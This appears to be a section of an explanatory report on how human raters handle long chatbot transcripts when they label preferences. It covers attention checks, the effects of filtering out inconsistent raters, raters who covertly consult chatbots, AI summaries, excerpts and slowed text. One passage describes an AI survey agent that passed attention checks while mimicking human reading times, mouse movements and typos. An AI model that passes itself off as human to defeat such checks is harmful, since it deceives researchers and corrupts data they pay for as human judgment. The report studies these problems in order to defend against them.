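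Content questions are more useful for measuring a whole group of raters. Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the average share they read:

c = (pass rate − 0.25) / 0.75

If raters pass 85% of randomly placed questions on 1,000-word transcripts and 55% on 10,000-word transcripts, they read about 80% of the short ones and 40% of the long ones. With 400 answers at each length, the standard errors would be two or three percentage points. The estimate counts anything a rater read and forgot as unread, but forgotten details can't help the rater choose. A developer could collect this data by asking one question per judgment, without excluding any raters.

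### What filtering does to the labels

Removing raters can change the result as well as reduce noise. Ghafouri and colleagues studied this with PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored how harmful various requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. For each rater, they measured how much the scores varied among requests on the same theme, such as self-harm, and divided that by the variation in random sets of the same rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores were no more alike within a theme than across themes.

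The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, filtering out the inconsistent raters changed the majority label (harmful or not) for 18.6% of requests.

The detailed results in an appendix don't fully match that figure. The researchers repeatedly drew panels of five raters. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels drawn only from the consistent half changed the majority label for 17 of the 150 requests in PluriHarms, or about 11%, and panels drawn only from the inconsistent half changed it for 11. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the headline figure may combine both comparisons. Either way, the choice of raters changed a sizeable share of the labels.

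Some labels would also change if the researchers kept a random half of the raters, because many requests are close calls. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the change comes from selecting consistent raters. We also don't know which labels are better. Ghafouri and colleagues say that whether this kind of filtering improves reward models is still an open question.

Raters can also be inconsistent while paying attention. In another dataset, one rater scored the same nine-word exchange, a user's "Hello" and a standard greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Skimming can't be the reason with so short an exchange. The rater probably had no real opinion about it. Ghafouri and colleagues add that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks.

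The PluriHarms requests were short too, typically a sentence or two. The results show that filtering can change labels, but we can't assume the same share would change for long transcripts.

### Filtering out unusual views

Filtering may remove people for holding unusual opinions, but Ghafouri and colleagues found that race, gender, age, education, income and politics predicted little of raters' inconsistency. Their model covered only 97 raters, so it could have missed small differences.

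When raters are giving opinions, though, removing the inconsistent ones also removes many of the more permissive opinions, because those raters judged requests less harshly. The way the researchers measured consistency could itself cause this difference in harshness. A rater who gives every request about self-harm a score of 90 looks perfectly consistent, while one who gives 90 to a request for methods and 10 to a request for help looks inconsistent but may be making a reasonable distinction.

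Some attention checks are more likely than others to penalize raters for their values rather than for failing to read. A question about whether the user mentioned an allergy has a factual answer, so it shouldn't penalize anyone's values. A planted comparison between two replies is riskier unless one reply is bad by almost any standard. Excluding raters who often disagree with the majority is the riskiest, especially on long transcripts. If eight of nine raters miss the user's nut allergy and choose the reply that suggests almond cake, the rater who read the whole conversation will look unreliable.

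Developers can reduce this risk by choosing the exclusion rules before they see the preferences and reporting the results with and without the excluded raters. If the two sets of labels differ, someone should read a sample of the disputed transcripts in full before deciding which set to trust.

### Raters who hand the reading to an AI

These checks are meant for people, but a rater can paste the transcript into a chatbot and ask which reply is better. Fortune's *A.I.’s exploitation of human workers could come back to bite it* (2023) reported that many Mechanical Turk workers had begun using AI to do their labeling. That year, researchers at the Swiss university EPFL estimated that 33% to 46% of workers had used a language model on a task summarizing medical abstracts.

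Ordinary attention checks are a poor defense against raters who use AI. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that takes online surveys, and it passed standard attention checks 99.8% of the time. It also imitated human reading times, mouse movements and typing mistakes. The agent was tested on survey questions rather than long transcripts, but length is more likely to deter a person than an AI. A rater paid a flat rate per task earns very little per hour by reading a 10,000-word history, but can finish in a minute or two by asking a chatbot.

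There is some evidence that contractors who work on OpenAI's models use AI. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an article for the news site 404 Media, uses leaked documents and real prompts to show that people were reading ChatGPT users' conversations. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) adds that these reviewers can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which gives them more to read.

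A week later, Cox (2026) described further internal documents in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. According to one, OpenAI projects can include more than 10,000 contractors. Some contractors check the work of others, and under the written rules they must look for AI use. They may not use AI themselves, including Grammarly, or AI detection tools, on the grounds that detection tools are unreliable. Mercor, which supplies some of the contractors, confirmed that it bans the use of language models to complete projects and removes people it confirms have broken the rule.

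The documents and Mercor's statement show that the rules exist. The only evidence of how often people break them comes from anonymous contractors. One told Cox that they saw AI use "all the time" and that many people had been caught. Another admitted to using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. These accounts are credible evidence that some contractors use AI, but we can't use them to estimate what share of judgments it affects.

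A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, said they chose at random or deliberately picked the worst output. If one rater in 20 always picked the worse reply, a preference that 80% of careful raters share would fall to 76% in the data. Planted items are well suited to catching such a rater, who would fail every one.

Catching raters who use AI is harder. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI (such as too many em dashes), and suspiciously fast work. But a rater who asks a chatbot which reply to choose and then clicks on that reply writes no text for reviewers to check, and can avoid seeming too fast by waiting before clicking.

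The resulting judgment may still be good, since a chatbot could notice the nut allergy that a hurried person would miss. But the developer is paying for human preferences, and could have asked a chatbot directly for far less money. AI judgments can also be a poor substitute for human ones. When Chang and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 to predict which replies their workers preferred, both did little better than guessing. Most of the replies had no obvious errors, so the choices depended largely on personal taste.

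If many raters consult the same chatbot, they will share its mistakes. Their agreement will rise, and a developer may take that as a sign of careful work. The developer could check for chatbot use by having some raters judge a sample of the same transcripts in a supervised room without access to AI. If raters working at home match a popular chatbot's choices much more often than the supervised raters do, some of the home raters are probably using it.

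## Does giving raters less to read improve their judgments?

Some raters secretly have a chatbot read the conversations for them. Developers could do something similar openly by having an AI summarize each long conversation before raters see it. They could also show raters only the user's original request, a list of the user's requests so far, or an excerpt. Each option saves reading time, but raters can judge well only if what they see includes the information their judgment should depend on.

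### The user's first request or an AI summary

In the film-recommendation experiment, Siro and colleagues also tested three replacements for the conversation history. Raters judged the same 40 replies without the earlier messages, but with one of these alongside:

- the user's own first request, which software found by searching the opening messages for phrases such as "looking for" and "recommend me"
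- a short statement by GPT-4, an OpenAI model, of what the user wanted
- a GPT-4 summary, meant to be less than half as long as the conversation

| Replacement for the history | Kappa for relevance | Kappa for usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| User's first request | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4's statement of the need | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4's summary | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Raters who saw only the first request agreed at least as well as raters with the full history, who had kappas of 0.70 and 0.56. The difference for relevance is tiny, about one reply in 40 if raters said yes and no equally often.

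GPT-4's statement did no better than showing raters no history, which gave kappas of 0.53 and 0.64. Siro and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 sometimes got the order of events wrong or lost the user's way of speaking. Raters also complained that the summaries didn't convey the user's emotions. For example, a summary might record that a user accepted a suggestion without showing whether they wrote "perfect!" or "I guess that could work".

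The researchers say that these shortcuts reduced the time raters needed, but they don't report times, and the saving was probably modest. They paid $0.40 per task, or about $14 an hour on average, which implies about 103 seconds per task. Reading the full history takes about 25 seconds, so removing it could save roughly a quarter of the time. A summary could save far more time on a 10,000-word history, but it could also miss far more.

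Agreement may also be high because raters who all see the same single sentence of evidence have little to disagree about. On usefulness, raters given summaries matched the other groups' verdicts more closely than raters given the first request did. Siro and colleagues therefore warn that raters given the first request may often have agreed on a label that wasn't the most accurate.

People looking for films in this dataset also tended to want the same thing throughout the conversation, which suits a method that shows only the first request. The researchers recommend AI-written context for conversations where the user's wishes change, but they didn't test it on such conversations. In the dessert example, the user mentions the nut allergy in the fourth message, so raters who saw only the first request could all pick the almond cake.

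### When a summary leaves something out

An AI summary might include the allergy, but it is hard to check for omissions. Siro and colleagues required each summary to mention at least two thirds of the films in the conversation, and replaced 15 that mentioned fewer. A summary could meet that requirement and still leave out the one film the user had already seen.

Even an imperfect summary could be better than hurried reading. Suppose a summary of the 60-turn dessert conversation includes the allergy 80% of the time. As before, 95% of raters who know about the allergy choose the nut-free recipe, as do 10% of those who don't. The majority of nine raters would then pick the wrong recipe about 20% of the time, compared with about 79% when each rater had time to read 32% of the full conversation.

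The summary's mistakes would be harder to catch, though. If the summary omits the allergy, none of the nine raters can know about it, and any two will agree 82% of the time. If nine hurried raters each read a different, random 32% of the conversation, at least one has a 97% chance of seeing the allergy. That rater will probably be outvoted, but a written reason such as "B has no nuts" could alert the developer.

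### A running list of what the user wants

In *Enhancing the Preference Extractor in Multi-turn Dialogues*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a more structured replacement for the dialogue history. Their workers recorded a customer's stated preferences as labels and values, such as "price: less than $50" or "color: red", and did not judge quality.

A worker reading a full conversation has to keep track of every time the customer changes their mind. The IterChat format replaces the earlier turns with a list of the customer's preferences so far and shows only the latest exchange in full. If the list contains a price limit and the customer now says "I like red", the worker only has to add the color.

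One professional and three temporary workers each labeled 288 items in both formats.

| Measure | Full conversation | List and latest exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for all 288 items | 4.08 hours | 2.92 hours |
| Average time per item | 51 seconds | 37 seconds |
| Items labeled exactly right | 73.42% | 84.37% |

The workers were 28% faster and also more accurate. Wang and colleagues report an accuracy gain of 11.95%, but their accuracy figures differ by 10.95 percentage points, a relative gain of about 15%. The share of items with mistakes fell by about 41%.

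These results are encouraging because the task had correct answers, so the researchers could measure accuracy directly instead of relying on agreement. But the conversations were short. The workers couldn't have read much more than about 200 words per item in 51 seconds. The paper also doesn't report which format the workers labeled first, and practice may have made them faster at the second.

The comparison also leaves out the work of making the list. The researchers appear to have used their food-preference data, for which GPT-4 turned existing lists into full conversations. But a developer with real conversations has to build the list from them, and a mistake can carry over into every later step. If workers built the list one exchange at a time, got each step right 84% of the time and never corrected an earlier mistake, it would be correct after five exchanges only 43% of the time.

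Judging quality also requires information that a list of the user's preferences leaves out. A rater who sees only "dessert, no nuts, eight guests" can rule out an almond cake, but can't tell that the chatbot has already suggested the same recipe three times, or that it said it would keep the cost down and then didn't.

### Rating therapy from 20 minutes

Rating recorded therapy sessions also takes a long time. In motivational interviewing, a counselor helps clients talk about their own reasons for changing a habit such as heavy drinking. Raters listen to recordings and score how well the counselor follows the method. *Rate My Therapist* estimates that every 20 minutes of recording takes 85 minutes of work, including training, and cites another estimate of 90 to 120 minutes.

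Raters of counseling sessions often hear only part of each one. CASAA's *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) code 4.2*, a rating system from an addiction research center at the University of New Mexico, has raters listen to one 20-minute segment once. At a typical speaking rate of 150 words a minute, that is about 3,000 words, which is longer than most of the complete conversations in chatbot studies.

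CASAA notes that the shorter method also leaves out "change talk", the client's own statements about changing, which longer rating systems capture. Raters can still score what the counselor does, but they lose a sign of whether it is working. A rating method that covered only a chatbot's replies would similarly leave out users' complaints about them.

The choice of segment matters too. In *Disseminating skills to carers of people with eating disorders*, raters assessed coaches who supported patients' families. They heard a random 20 minutes of each selected session. The researchers excluded the first and last five minutes to make the excerpt more informative, but a coach would then lose no points for opening badly or ending without agreeing on what to do next.

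How much of a conversation raters need depends on how steady its quality is. Suppose a 50-minute session consists of ten five-minute passages. Let ρ be the share of variation in passage scores that comes from lasting differences between sessions, while the rest comes from ups and downs within them. If raters score n of N passages, chosen at random, the expected correlation between their average and the average for the whole session is

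√[(ρ + (1 − ρ) / N) / (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)]

| Quality within a session | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varies a lot (ρ = 0.1) | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Fairly steady (ρ = 0.3) | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Very steady (ρ = 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

Ten minutes of a very steady session are more informative than 20 minutes of one that varies a lot. The formula assumes raters make no mistakes and the passages are scattered through the session. A single continuous excerpt would probably be less informative, because neighboring passages tend to be similar.

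A chatbot's warmth or clarity may be steady enough for raters to judge from an excerpt, but they can't reliably judge from one whether it respected a user's nut allergy, because the evidence may be in just two places in the transcript.

### One full reader or five partial readers

Reading a 6,000-word transcript of 60 turns takes about 25 minutes. A developer can spend that time on one rater who reads the whole transcript or on five raters who each read a fifth. The five can read the same fifth or different fifths.

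Suppose that a single rater who reads a whole conversation judges a steady quality, such as clarity, with a reliability of 0.30, as in the earlier Spearman-Brown example. Rater error then accounts for the other 0.70 of the variation. Suppose also that the quality varies from one fifth of the conversation to another, so that reading only one fifth adds 0.20 to the variation. Averaging five raters' scores reduces the 0.70 to 0.14. The extra 0.20 remains if they all read the same fifth, but disappears if each reads a different one.

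The last two columns give the chance that at least one rater notices a specific fault, assuming raters notice 91.2% of such faults in the text they read. That rate is the accuracy of untimed readers on the QuALITY reading test.

| How the 25 minutes are spent | Reliability for a steady quality | Fault in one place | Contradiction 40 turns apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater, everything | 0.30 | 91% | 83% |
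| Five raters, same fifth | 0.47 | 20% | 0% |
| Five raters, different fifths | 0.68 | 91% | 0% |

When a quality is steady across a transcript, five raters who each read a different fifth are clearly better than one rater who reads it all. This holds even if people make larger errors when they read less. If the variation due to those errors doubled, the five raters would still have a reliability of about 0.52.

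If five raters each read a different fifth of a transcript, only one of them can see a fault that occurs in one place, and the other four would outvote that rater. Developers should therefore ask raters who read only part of a transcript to report specific problems, and have someone check every report.

Some faults don't show up in any single excerpt:

- The chatbot contradicts something it said much earlier.
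- It forgets a requirement or repeats advice that has already failed.
- It gives in gradually, like a tutor whose hints add up to the full answer.
- It never finishes the task, and the excerpt stops before the end.

Excerpts work even worse when raters compare two replies to a shared history, because every rater has to read both replies. With a 10,000-word history and two 280-word replies, one rater needs about 44 minutes to read everything. If five raters split those 44 minutes, they could read only 78% of the history between them, and most would still vote without knowing about the allergy.

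A developer could instead separate the reading from the judging. Five people could each read a fifth of the history and note anything that might affect the answer to the user's last message. Nine raters would then read these notes and the two replies. If the notes came to 300 words, the five readers would spend a combined 42 minutes or so on the history and the nine raters would spend about 33 minutes on the notes and replies, for a total of an hour and a quarter. If all nine raters read everything, they would spend almost seven hours in total.

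If the notes left out the allergy, all nine raters would miss it. Having two people read each fifth would reduce the chance of that from about 9% to under 1%, if their oversights were independent. The total reading time would still be under two hours, not counting the time needed to write the notes. The note-takers could also miss contradictions between fifths, unless they recorded the chatbot's promises as well as the user's requirements.

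### Slowing the text down instead

Developers could also try to get raters to read the full text by controlling how quickly it appears. *Forcing respondents of online surveys to slow down* (Revilla, Ochoa and colleagues, 2014) describes Kapelner and Chandler's 2010 test of this on Mechanical Turk workers. Some workers had to wait before they could click "continue", while others had the same wait but also saw the words fade in at 250 a minute. Both methods improved the quality of answers and led more people to quit, and both effects were stronger when the words faded in.

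Revilla and colleagues ran a larger set of tests on an online survey panel in Mexico, with 200 to 250 people in each group. Some people had to spend a minimum time on each page. Others saw the question first, then the answers, then the "next" button. Others saw the text appear letter by letter. The table compares the groups with delays based on 250 words a minute with a group that had no delay.

| Measure | No delay | Minimum time | Text in blocks | Letter by letter |
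|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time | 22.7 minutes | 32.6 minutes | 33.3 minutes | 34.3 minutes |
| Gave identical answers throughout at least one set of questions | 10% | 8% | 6% | 3% |
| Passed the attention check | 24% | 34% | 3% | 8% |
| Quit partway | 35% | 40% | 30% | 31% |
| Complained about the speed | 8% | 29% | 32% | 41% |

People gave fewer identical answers when the text appeared letter by letter. Identical answers also declined in the other two groups, but those declines could be due to chance. None of the differences in quitting were statistically significant in these groups. In other groups, people could adjust the speed, and most ended up with a slower one. In those adjustable groups, 47% of people with a minimum time quit, compared with 30% of those with no delay.

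The pass rates of 3% and 8% on the attention check probably reflect a design mistake. People were supposed to choose several options in a column, but the next column appeared as soon as they chose one, which suggested that they could move on. Similarly, if each new turn of a transcript appeared when the rater clicked, raters might keep clicking until they reached the two replies.

Showing text more slowly doesn't guarantee that people understand it, either. Before the survey, people who could adjust the speed read a short passage at their chosen pace and answered a question about it. Only 63% answered correctly, and another 18% said they hadn't been able to read the passage properly. Some may not have been used to text that appears gradually.

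These were survey questions, not long transcripts. At 250 words a minute, a 10,000-word history would take 40 minutes to appear, so nine raters would spend a total of six hours on it before seeing either reply.
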